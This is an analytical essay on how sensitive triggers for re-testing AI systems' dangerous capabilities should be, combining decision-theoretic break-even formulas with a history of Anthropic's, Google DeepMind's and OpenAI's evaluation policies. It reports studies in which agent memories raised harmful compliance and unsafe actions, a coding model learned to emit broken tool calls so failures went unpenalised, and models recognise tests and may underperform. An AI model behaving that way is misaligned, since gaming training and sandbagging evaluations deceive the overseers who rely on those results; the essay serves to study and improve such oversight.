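# How sensitive should reassessment triggers be? Weighing the cost of testing AI systems against missed capability thresholds

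## The decision: when a full assessment is worth its cost

A reassessment trigger is a rule, set in advance, for when the operator of an AI system must test it again for dangerous abilities. Companies that build the most capable AI models already test them before release for skills that could do severe harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, and use the results to help choose each model's safeguards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Staff define a level of capability at which misuse could occur, tie it to a measurable score on a set of tasks, and add safeguards only if the model turns out to have the capability.

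That arrangement works as long as the system in use is the same as the one tested. But many deployed systems keep changing, and at some point the old result stops being good evidence. The operator must then decide how readily to test again. A thorough test takes money and scarce expert time, but delaying it risks leaving a dangerous ability available to the public without anyone knowing.

### How an assessment goes out of date

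An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents improve with experience, describes a learning agent at stage n as a pair (θₙ, sₙ). The first part, θₙ, is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The second, sₙ, is its persistent state, meaning the notes, saved skills and other records that the surrounding software keeps and feeds back to the model. New experience can change the weights, the state or both, which produces a new pair (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁). An assessment at stage n measures only the pair at that stage, and later pairs may behave differently.

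A deployed model's weights can change several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. In a cycle of about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, converts them into a reward signal, adjusts the weights, and runs test suites to check whether the new version has got worse. At one point the model unintentionally learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those examples and so never penalised them. Cursor's staff noticed and fixed this. But a thorough test for hazardous skills can't fit inside a five-hour cycle if it takes experts even one day.

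Persistent state, such as memory, can change how safely an agent behaves even when its weights stay fixed. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models a memory of harmless web tasks and then asked them to do harmful ones. Every model complied more often than it had without the memory. The rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of equal length, the rates stayed close to their original levels, which suggests that the content of the memories caused the increase, rather than the longer prompt. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger shift in a coding agent, whose refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it had distilled strategies from three rounds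 of ordinary programming problems.

Newer models have the same weakness. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had simulated users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during trivial coding chores. The agents wrote notes about this and carried them into simulated high-stakes tasks. In those tasks, the share of episodes with an unsafe action rose from under 1% to 66–81% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 35–58% for Claude Opus 4.7.

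These memory experiments all concern what an agent is willing to do. There is less evidence about what it is able to do, which is what a test for hazardous capability measures. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of experience by running each system with and without its memory of earlier problems and comparing the scores. On work such as database queries and sales forecasts, the best system captured about a quarter of the improvement open to it. Deliberate modification gets quicker results. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) reports that less than $36 of computing can improve an agent's cybersecurity capabilities by 40%. Capability can therefore rise after release, but none of these studies observed a deployed agent learning enough to pass a danger level. A decision rule has to include a judgment of how probable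 that is.

### Four outcomes and who pays for them

A full assessment is a thorough test of whether a system has a hazardous capability, in which experts try to draw out the system's best performance. This effort, called elicitation, may involve prompting, tools or extra training. A capability threshold is a level of hazardous capability at which the system needs stronger safeguards. A crossing is the moment the system's true capability passes the threshold, whether or not anyone notices. The detection lag is the time, or the growth in capability, between the crossing and its discovery.

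Because some lag is likely, a developer can set its tests to raise the alarm below the threshold, leaving a safety buffer between the two. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that this works only if warning signs appear before the dangerous capability does, and early enough for a test to fall in between. If the buffer is narrower than the developer expected, the system can pass through it between two scheduled tests.

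The two basic kinds of trigger are event triggers, which fire on a measured change in the system or its use, and calendar triggers, which fire after a fixed time. An operator can combine them so that whichever fires first prompts an assessment. In each case, there are four possible outcomes.

| | A crossing has happened | No crossing has happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fires** | True alarm: the operator pays for the assessment and, if it finds the crossing, for the safeguards | False alarm: the operator pays for an assessment with nothing to find |
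| **Trigger stays silent** | Miss: outsiders carry most of the harm until somebody discovers the crossing | Correct silence: nobody pays |

A trigger's sensitivity is the probability that it fires when the model has crossed a capability threshold. Raising it usually means more false alarms, and the burden of these goes beyond computing. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, count the work of designing a test and fitting it into the company's systems, the hours of the people who run it, and the intrusion when testers need access to sensitive parts of the model or have to disrupt its deployment. False alarms also make the people who must respond to them less attentive, which is a well-known problem in hospitals.

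The table doesn't show who bears each loss. An operator pays the full cost of a false alarm but may bear only a small part of the harm from a miss, since the victims of a cyberattack are mostly other people. If the operator counts only its own losses, it will set a trigger that is too insensitive from everyone else's point of view. The loss in the calculation therefore has to include harm to outsiders.

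The assessment can also err, independently of the trigger. Barnett and Thiergart stress that a test establishes only a lower bound on ability, because a model that has a skill may still fail if the testers ask badly. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one class of software flaw in an early benchmark. With better supporting software, it managed 71% on a first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then act differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

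The chance of detection also depends on timing. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) proposes a mathematical model in which danger lies on a single scale and a test for a level above the system's true level always comes back negative. The chance of detecting a crossing is therefore zero when it happens and rises as capability moves further past the threshold. A single detection probability, such as the 80% in the example further on, is a simplification that fits older crossings better than recent ones.

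### What a test result is worth

Decision theorists have a standard way to calculate what a test is worth. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the general theory in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). The decision-maker starts with A, the action that looks best on present knowledge. For each possible test result, they work out which action would then be best and how much better it would be than A. The sum of these improvements, each weighted by the probability of its result, is the value of information. This is the expected improvement in the decision from learning the result before making it. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* treats this value as the most a decision-maker should pay for the result.

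Before the cost of the test is subtracted, this value can't be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the result and go ahead with A. It can easily be zero. If A remains the best action after every possible result, each improvement is zero, and so is their sum. Suppose an operator has already switched on its strongest safeguards and would keep them on whatever the result of an assessment. The assessment then has no value for that decision, even if there is a high chance that the system has crossed a threshold. It would have some value if a clean result would let the operator relax the safeguards, or if a bad one would lead it to withdraw the system.

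This waste has occurred in medicine. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier studies in which health workers gave malaria drugs to patients whose rapid test was negative, so the clinics paid for tests that did not change the treatment. An operator can avoid this by writing down, before it runs an assessment, what it will do on each result. If it would do the same thing whatever the result, it should skip the assessment and save the money.

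### The rule for a single decision

Suppose an operator is running its system without the stronger safeguards and will carry on like that unless an assessment finds a crossing. A signal has come in, or some time has passed, and it must decide whether to run a full assessment now or wait for the next scheduled one. Six quantities matter:

- p is the probability that a crossing has already happened.
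- C is the cost of the assessment.
- b is the probability that the assessment detects a crossing, if there has been one.
- L is the loss that the operator averts by finding the crossing now, net of what the safeguards cost.
- a is the probability that the assessment reports a crossing when there has been none.
- F is the cost of acting on such a false positive, for instance by restricting a harmless product.

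If the operator waits, its expected loss is pL. If it tests, it pays C for certain. It still suffers the loss when there has been a crossing and the assessment misses it, which adds p(1 − b)L, and it pays for a false positive with probability (1 − p)a, which adds (1 − p)aF. Testing is worthwhile when

C + p(1 − b)L + (1 − p)aF ≤ pL

or, after cancelling, when C + (1 − p)aF ≤ pbL. Now divide both sides by 1 − p. Since 1/(1 − p) equals 1 + p/(1 − p), the condition becomes one on the odds of a crossing:

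**p/(1 − p) ≥ (C + aF)/(bL − C)**

This holds only if bL is larger than C. Otherwise, even if a crossing were certain, the assessment would cost at least as much as it could be expected to save, so no value of p justifies it.

Doctors have used almost the same algebra since Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in the 1970s. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula for a test that costs nothing, which is the rule above with C set to zero. It also gives a formula for an upper limit, the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat without testing, because even a negative result would leave the probability too high to withhold treatment. Bisoffi and colleagues put that limit at 3.2% for malaria in small children with fever during the rainy season in Burkina Faso, without counting financial costs. The actual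 probability of malaria in those children was 63%, so testing them first made no sense.

An AI operator has the corresponding option of switching on safeguards without an assessment. If the safeguards work, and F is what they cost when there was no need for them, then testing beats acting at once only while

p/(1 − p) ≤ ((1 − a)F − C)/((1 − b)L + C)

Full assessments belong in the range between the two limits. The range shrinks as safeguards get cheaper, and it can vanish.

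### How strong a cheap signal has to be

Operators can't run a full assessment every day to find out whether they need one, so they watch cheaper signals: a short automated test, a jump in task success, a change in what users ask for. Bayes' rule gives the effect of a signal on the odds. The odds after the signal equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the signal after a crossing divided by the probability of seeing it without one. For a trigger, that is its sensitivity divided by its probability of a false alarm. A signal justifies a full assessment when

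likelihood ratio ≥ [(C + aF)/(bL − C)] ÷ [prior odds of a crossing]

The figures in this example are hypothetical and chosen for easy arithmetic. A full assessment costs $1 million. An undetected crossing costs $100 million a year, and the next scheduled assessment is 0.2 years (about ten weeks) away, so L is $20 million. The assessment detects a crossing with probability 0.8 and never gives a false positive, so a is zero. The rule then requires odds of 1/(16 − 1), or 1 to 15, a probability of 6.25%.

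If the operator puts the chance of a crossing at 2% before any signal, that is too low to justify a full assessment. The odds are 0.0204 and need to reach 0.0667, so the signal has to be about 3.3 times likelier after a crossing than without one. A trigger that catches 70% of crossings would qualify if it fires falsely at most about 21% of the time, which is not a demanding standard. A trigger may be set correctly even if most of its firings are false alarms. At the break-even point, 15 of every 16 are false. The 16 assessments cost $16 million, and the one real crossing among them, detected with probability 0.8, saves an expected $16 million.

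A signal with fewer false alarms is worth paying for. If the false-alarm probability drops to 7% while sensitivity stays at 70%, the trigger fires in about 8.3% of ten-week periods, and the net gain is roughly $141,000 per period after the cost of the assessments it prompts. The operator should spend at most that much on the monitoring itself. On the same assumptions, running a full assessment every period without a signal would lose $680,000 per period.

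The answer depends heavily on how long the operator would otherwise wait. In the figures below, the other assumptions stay fixed, including the 2% starting probability.

| Time to next scheduled assessment | Loss averted (L) | Break-even probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $100M | 1.25% | None: test now |
| 0.5 years | $50M | 2.5% | 1.3 |
| 0.2 years | $20M | 6.25% | 3.3 |
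| 0.05 years | $5M | 25% | 16.3 |

So an event trigger should become less sensitive as the next scheduled assessment approaches. A trigger with one fixed setting will either not be sensitive enough just after an assessment or be too sensitive just before one. How far apart to space scheduled assessments is a separate problem, and reliability engineers have a formula for it. The table also assumes that the next scheduled assessment is certain to find anything that an assessment now would find. If it could also miss the crossing, L is larger than shown and the break-even probability is lower.

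False positives raise the break-even probability for an assessment, and cheap safeguards lower the probability above which an assessment is no longer worthwhile. If the assessment wrongly reports a crossing 5% of the time, at a cost of $5 million each, the break-even probability rises from 6.25% to about 7.7%. With no false positives and the same $5 million cost for needless safeguards, the upper limit is about 44%, above which the operator should switch the safeguards on without waiting for an assessment. If ten weeks of needless safeguards would cost less than about $1.33 million, the assessment is never worth its cost, and the operator should either leave the safeguards off or turn them on, depending on p.

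In line with this reasoning, Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to burdensome ones only when the cheap ones are inconclusive or point to higher risk. They illustrate this with three tests of a model's ability to find software flaws. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, points the model to the faulty code. A model that fails even with that help is unlikely to succeed without it, so failure is strong evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio close to 0. Success is only weak evidence of danger, with a ratio not far above 1, because the real task is much harder. The test is therefore useful for deciding when to skip a full assessment, but success alone may fall short of the ratio of 3.3 needed to order one.

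### Pricing a catastrophe

The $100 million is the weakest number in the example. Some of the harms that capability thresholds are meant to prevent, such as mass deaths from an engineered disease, have no market price, and many people will think it wrong or meaningless to invent one. The chosen price can also determine the result. Bisoffi and colleagues valued a death averted at between €525 and €3,150, using benchmarks for cost-effective health spending. For adults, at the higher figure, the standard malaria drugs were worth their cost once the probability of malaria reached 52.5%. At the lower figure, they were not worth their cost even for a patient who certainly had the disease.

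Break-even analysis avoids part of this problem. The operator fixes p and solves for L, instead of choosing L and solving for p. With no false positives, testing is worth its cost if L ≥ C/(pb). At p = 1%, with C at $1 million and b at 0.8, that threshold is $125 million. The operator then only has to judge whether a catastrophe would be worse than a $125 million loss, not estimate its full cost. That seems easy for a successful attack on a power grid or an outbreak of disease. Bisoffi and colleagues use the same method in reverse to compute a "maximal test cost", the price above which a test is never worth buying. For feverish adults in the rainy season, it was €0.64, which was less than the test's actual price of €0.71.

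The reply works best when L is clearly above or below the break-even point. But L is the expected loss over the waiting period, so it depends on how likely it is that, after a crossing, someone misuses the system or the system goes wrong before the next assessment. If a crossing left unnoticed for ten weeks has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a disaster, the disaster must cost more than $125 billion for the test to pay at p = 1%. A decision that looked easy is now hard because the probability of harm is harder to judge than its cost.

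Probabilities this small are a poor basis for the decision. The break-even loss rises tenfold when p falls from 1% to 0.1%, and no operator has a record of past crossings from which to tell the two apart. Experts do badly at this sort of weighing even with good data. De Rooij and colleagues report that most physicians say they would not treat a patient for tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations from the known harms put the threshold at 2% to 3%. One explanation they offer is that doctors feel worse about harm they cause by treating than about harm they allow by not treating. An operator that has to restrict its own product on uncertain evidence could easily show the same reluctance.

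If a dangerous model can recognise a test and underperform, the detection probability b may be lowest where the potential loss is greatest. With b at 0.2 instead of 0.8, the break-even loss at p = 1% is $500 million. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) show that when people can't settle on probabilities at all, the value of information can be negative, depending on the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity.

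The rule also fails when L is very large. If the operator treats the loss as practically unlimited, every assessment is justified, every day, at any p above zero. But a limited number of people can run a good assessment, and a team that spends this week on a faint signal in one system is unavailable for a strong signal in another. Break-even analysis can show that both assessments are worth doing, but not which to do first. To decide that, the operator must at least rank the losses, which brings back much of the judgment that the method was supposed to avoid. Mougan and colleagues, writing about what a regulator may fairly demand, call weighing a test's information against its burden an open challenge, and they expect the final choice to need a normative judgment informed by science. If the operator alone makes that judgment, its incentives favor testing too little, because it bears the full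 cost of every false alarm and only part of the loss from each miss.

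## Anthropic's assessment intervals and safety buffer, 2023 to 2026

An operator can counter that incentive by publishing its testing rule in advance, so that outsiders can hold it to the rule. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. It has since issued eight more versions, lengthening the maximum gap between scheduled assessments from three months to six and dropping its numerical safety buffer. It has explained most of these changes in public and admitted some failures to follow its own rule.

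### The 2023 rule

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. It rises fourfold when a new model performs as well as an older design would have with four times the computing power, whether the gain came from more chips or better algorithms. The compute trigger covered new and larger models, while the three-month trigger covered later gains from fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks) and better tools.

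Anthropic said it was worried that a company intending to stop below a capability threshold might pass it before the test results came in. Developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes extra work, and a serious test can be slow because the testers will probably have to fine-tune the model first. Anthropic designed its tests to give early warning and aimed for a safety buffer of 6x in effective compute, larger than the 4x assessment interval, so that training could continue during testing.

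The policy also specified what Anthropic would do after an alarm. If the security measures for the next level of risk were ready, it would apply them and continue training. If they weren't, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, staff would write a better test; otherwise, training would stay paused until the measures were ready. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down its weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

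### What a buffer has to cover

In the worst case, the 4x and 6x figures leave little room. Suppose a model scores just below the alarm level, which is 6x below the capability threshold. Anthropic continues training and tests again when effective compute has grown fourfold. The model is then only 6/4 = 1.5x short of the threshold, and it keeps growing during the test. If effective compute grows by a factor of g per year, the remaining 1.5x lasts

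t = 12 × ln(1.5) / ln(g) months.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time until 1.5x is used up | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 2.1 months | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 35x | 1.4 months | 2.4x | 5.9x |
| 100x | 1.1 months | 3.2x | 10x |
| 1,000x | 0.7 months | 5.6x | 32x |

The 35x row uses Anthropic's rough estimate of average annual growth at the frontier from 2018 to 2024, given in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The 1,000x row represents roughly two years of that growth in a single year. A testing team that needs a month has some time to spare at 35x and almost none at 100x.

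More generally, a buffer is large enough only if

**B ≥ G × A × E**

where B is the buffer, G is growth over the interval between tests, A is growth while the assessment runs, and E is the factor by which the test may understate the model's ability. All four are multiples of effective compute. In the 2023 rule B is 6 and G is 4, so A × E can't exceed 1.5. If the testers understate the model by a factor of 1.2, the room left for growth during the test shrinks to 1.25x, which lasts 23 days at 35x a year. If they understate it by 1.5, they have used up the buffer before the test begins.

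Errors of that size are plausible. In Barnett and Thiergart's example, better supporting software alone took GPT-4 Turbo from rare to frequent success. That gap isn't small, although there is no standard way to convert it into effective compute.

The condition also assumes that danger rises steadily with effective compute, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities may change suddenly with scale. If they do, a model can be 6x below a threshold in compute but only slightly below it in ability.

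The condition also doesn't include the time needed to put safeguards in place, because the 2023 rule required training to stop when the alarm was triggered. An operator whose deployed system keeps learning would have to freeze its updates to get the same protection. Otherwise, the buffer needs a fourth factor to cover growth between the test result and the moment the safeguards work.

A developer can increase its headroom by testing more often. Anthropic suggested in 2023 that higher levels of risk might call for a test at every 2x increase in effective compute. With the same 6x buffer, that would have left 3x of headroom instead of 1.5x, enough for 3.7 months of growth at 35x a year.

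### Three days late

Anthropic reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024. According to Anthropic's online log of policy changes (2026), staff had finished the latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended and used the extra time to improve their elicitation. At 35x a year, effective compute grows by about 3% in three days, so the delay itself hardly mattered.

Two other findings were more serious. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, staff had not designed the tests to establish the 6x buffer. Anthropic explained that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It therefore knew G but not E, so nobody could tell whether 6x was enough. The company judged the risk minimal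 because capabilities were still improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it accepted that it might need quantitative predictions later.

Version 2.0, issued the same month, extended the calendar interval to six months and removed the 6x figure for the buffer. According to the policy's changelog, the three-month deadline had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods, and the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic also stopped naming its tests in advance, reasoning that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger warnings far too early.

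The argument about rushed testing is reasonable. If testers don't let a model reason step by step, they may miss a threshold crossing however often they repeat the test. The people who run the tests would also be the ones improving them. A longer interval with better tests could find crossings sooner, depending on how much the tests improve. Reliability engineers have a formula for this tradeoff, but the changelog contains no figures on the improvement.

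But three months is a long extension to fix a three-day delay. A two-week grace period would have been more than enough. A developer that can't measure its buffer normally has reason to test more often, because the interval is the only part of the condition it fully controls.

Anthropic's own growth figures support the same conclusion. Its 35x estimate multiplies 4.2x a year from more computing power, 2.8x from better algorithms, and an informal 3x from improvements after training. The 4x trigger covers the first two and the calendar trigger covers the third. Just before either trigger fires, a model could have gained almost 4x from training, multiplied by any gains from later improvements. Over three months, those improvements come to 1.3x, for a total of 5.3x, which is within the 6x buffer. Over six months, they come to 1.7x, for a total of 6.9x, which exceeds it. The longer interval was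 therefore incompatible with the old buffer even if the tests were instant and perfectly accurate.

### A quick check before the full assessment

From October 2024, Anthropic ran a preliminary check to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive assessment. A model needed one if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through one, meaning that automated tests in risky fields showed at least a 4x rise in effective compute, or that six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Otherwise, the model needed no further testing.

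Anthropic counted the later improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their effect. Time is a poor substitute, since six months count the same whether elicitation methods improved greatly or not at all. However, the time-based trigger would have been almost the only protection for a deployed system that learns from its users. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during a model's initial training, so an agent that became more capable through its notes and saved skills might never set off the 4x trigger.

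The comprehensive assessment had to support the case that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold. Staff had to map the likely threats, test versions without safety training, and draw out as much of the model's ability as a realistic attacker could. They also had to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round of testing, and this forecast replaced the fixed buffer.

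If staff couldn't show that a model was below the threshold, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed it. This partly offset the loosening, because doubt now led to safeguards. This rule became relevant in February 2026, when Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research but found this increasingly hard to rule out. The company did not want to rely on such subjective judgments alone. It had already promised a report on sabotage risk for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Adopting a fairly undemanding safeguard like this without waiting for a test to settle the matter is sensible when the test has become unreliable.

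If a model was only just below a threshold, a footnote in the policy let the officer limit further training to less than the usual 4x until stronger safeguards were in place. The break-even rule supports this, because a model that starts closer to a threshold is more likely to cross it. But this limit was optional and shortened only the compute interval. The six-month interval stayed the same however close the model was to the threshold.

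### When the clock stops

Whether the 2024 evaluations were late depends on how one reads the rule. The 2023 text committed Anthropic to "conduct an evaluation" every three months, which could mean starting one or finishing one. The review used the completion date and found a breach, because the evaluations finished three days late. If they took more than three days, they started on time. Anthropic called the definition ambiguous and changed it. Under the new wording, the comprehensive assessment starts at the six-month mark, and staff should "ideally" finish it and reach a decision within about a month.

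The choice affects how long a model can be past a capability threshold before anyone notices. For example, a one-month assessment that examines the model as it stood on the first day would miss a threshold crossed just after that day.

| How the interval is counted | Longest lag with a 3-month interval | Longest lag with a 6-month interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start of one assessment to end of the next | 3 months | 6 months |
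| Start to start, or end to end | 4 months | 7 months |
| End of one assessment to start of the next | 5 months | 8 months |

Under the review's interpretation, the 2023 rule allowed a lag of three or four months. The later wording doubled the stated interval to six months and allows a lag of seven or eight, depending on whether the six months run from the beginning or the end of the previous assessment.

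Each reading has an advantage. Only a finishing date limits the lag, because nobody can act on a result before it exists. But a fixed finishing date tempts testers to cut their elicitation short, which is the problem Anthropic described. A rule could avoid both faults by setting a date to start and a later date to finish, with a buffer large enough for the whole period. The 2024 wording comes close, except that "ideally" makes the finishing date a target and the buffer is no longer given as a number.

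### Risk Reports from 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying the new version would keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its safeguards as well as its models' capabilities. The current version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), 3.4, took effect on July 8. No newer version had appeared by mid-November, when Zinner (2026) found in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was the August Risk Report.

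The 4x trigger no longer applies, but two events between reports require Anthropic to analyse a single model separately. The first is the public release of a model that Anthropic determines is significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. The second is a determination by Anthropic that a model used only by its own staff could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or from automated research, in which case it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

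Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also concluded that it could not say far in advance which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Competition is a serious argument against pausing, but a weaker one against testing. A developer can test its models every three months without falling far behind its rivals, though the work takes up skilled staff.

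The new rules are stricter in some ways. The scheduled tests in the earlier versions covered only a model's capabilities, and Anthropic assessed safeguards separately. A Risk Report has to cover both, including whether the safeguards work and how they have changed. The policy also provides for outside reviewers. Anthropic publishes more between reports than it has to, and its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is part of an effort to release separate findings more often.

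The 30-day rule is weak because the 30 days allowed for publication start only when staff "determine" that an internal model is significantly more dangerous. The rule does not limit the time between the model crossing the threshold and that determination. If staff take four months to recognise the change, the 30 days begin after those four months.

"Significantly" also leaves room for judgment. SC Media reported in *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) that Anthropic had an unreleased system called Model 2 in heavy internal use by August. The company described it as a noticeable improvement on Claude Mythos 5, but a smaller leap than the earlier Mythos Preview had been. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a noticeable improvement is a significant one. The 4x trigger was also open to dispute, but it at least set a specific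 number.

A dispute over this kind of wording arose within weeks of the rewrite. gentic.news described an allegation that Anthropic had failed to publish a required discussion of Mythos Preview, which the company announced on April 7. Anthropic's documentation called the model significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, so the allegation depends on whether the April release counted as a public deployment. Seven weeks later, Version 3.3 revised the rules for these discussions. The episode is weak evidence of a breach, but it shows that an event trigger needs a clear definition of the event. Such a definition is even harder to write for a system that updates several times a day and has no release date.

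Version 3.4 also lets a Risk Report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says staff can be more thorough if they don't have to work in last-minute changes, a reason similar to the one it gave in 2024. With reports six months apart, a change just after one report's coverage date may not appear in a Risk Report for about seven months, unless it prompts a separate analysis first.

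The August report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15, so it used the full 30 days. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, had been sceptical of Risk Reports but now says he was wrong, because Anthropic revealed alarming facts it could have withheld. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he also writes that a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier now "seems like quite a while". At 35x a year, effective compute grows by a factor of 1.3 in 30 days. At twice that pace, it grows by a factor of about 1.8, which is more than the whole headroom in the 2023 rule.

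### What the reports missed

The August report disclosed a failure that no change to the assessment interval would have prevented. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers, automated filters that block help with biological weapons. The filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, points out that nobody had noticed the eleven-month gap and that its discovery led Anthropic to raise an earlier risk rating.

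Anthropic's first *Risk Report* (February 2026) came out about nine months into the eleven-month gap in filter coverage. It rated the danger from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible. Anthropic examined the safeguards for the report and still missed the gap. More frequent reports would have repeated the error unless somebody had checked whether the filters were running on all the traffic. Version 2.2 had required Anthropic to re-approve these safeguards at least once a year, but an eleven-month gap could fall entirely between two annual approvals.

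The gap concerned a safeguard rather than a model's capabilities. The August report also revealed that the best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated: models now score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further growth. The February report had already mentioned the need for new methods as the old ones saturated. Running a saturated test every month instead of every six months adds cost but almost no information.

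METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of this part of the February report in May. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR looked at the same question again after August.

This threshold concerns the speed of progress across models, so it is especially hard to tell when it has been crossed. Anthropic considers it met if the company observes or expects AI progress at twice its former rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. In August, Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report.

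*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's later estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. With that much uncertainty, a reading of 1.97 can't show whether the company is above or below a limit of 2. A safety buffer is meant for this situation, but the policy no longer had a numerical one.

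METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, even though most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. Outsiders can't check either view very well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

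Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing. It based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. If the crossing had happened by July 15, the detection lag was almost four months. Otherwise the declaration came early, as a safety buffer is meant to ensure. Counting expected crossings keeps a buffer without fixing its size, but the size then depends on forecasts, and Zinner notes that Anthropic does not specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

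In the same series of filings, Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had already happened. Because of the share offering's timetable, investors also learned of the threshold decision about three months before the next Risk Report was due, which was sooner than the safety policy would have required.

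Anthropic can still slow down if its safeguards aren't ready, regardless of its assessment schedule. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. On November 30 it delayed the release of its newest model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking, as reported in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could be longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Hacking, the danger that led to the delay, is not among the four for which version 3.4 sets a threshold.

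## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and OpenAI's two-stage tests

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also started with numerical intervals between tests and later dropped them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, published in May 2024, set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's December 2023 draft, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, called for tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled. At the 35x annual growth that Anthropic estimated, effective compute doubles in about 2.3 months and increases sixfold in about six months.

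Neither company's current framework contains these numbers. Google DeepMind now sets an alert threshold that its staff can adjust as progress speeds up or slows down. OpenAI runs cheap automated tests on new models and uses the results to decide when to pay for expert investigations.

### Why developers test at intervals

Shah and colleagues, writing about Google DeepMind's approach, say that in practice developers can't run dangerous-capability tests constantly. Designing the tests takes an enormous amount of work to understand how harm could happen. Many direct tests would also be unethical or too expensive. Testers can't let an amateur try to build a biological weapon with a model's help, so they use substitutes, such as checking whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on making a pathogen.

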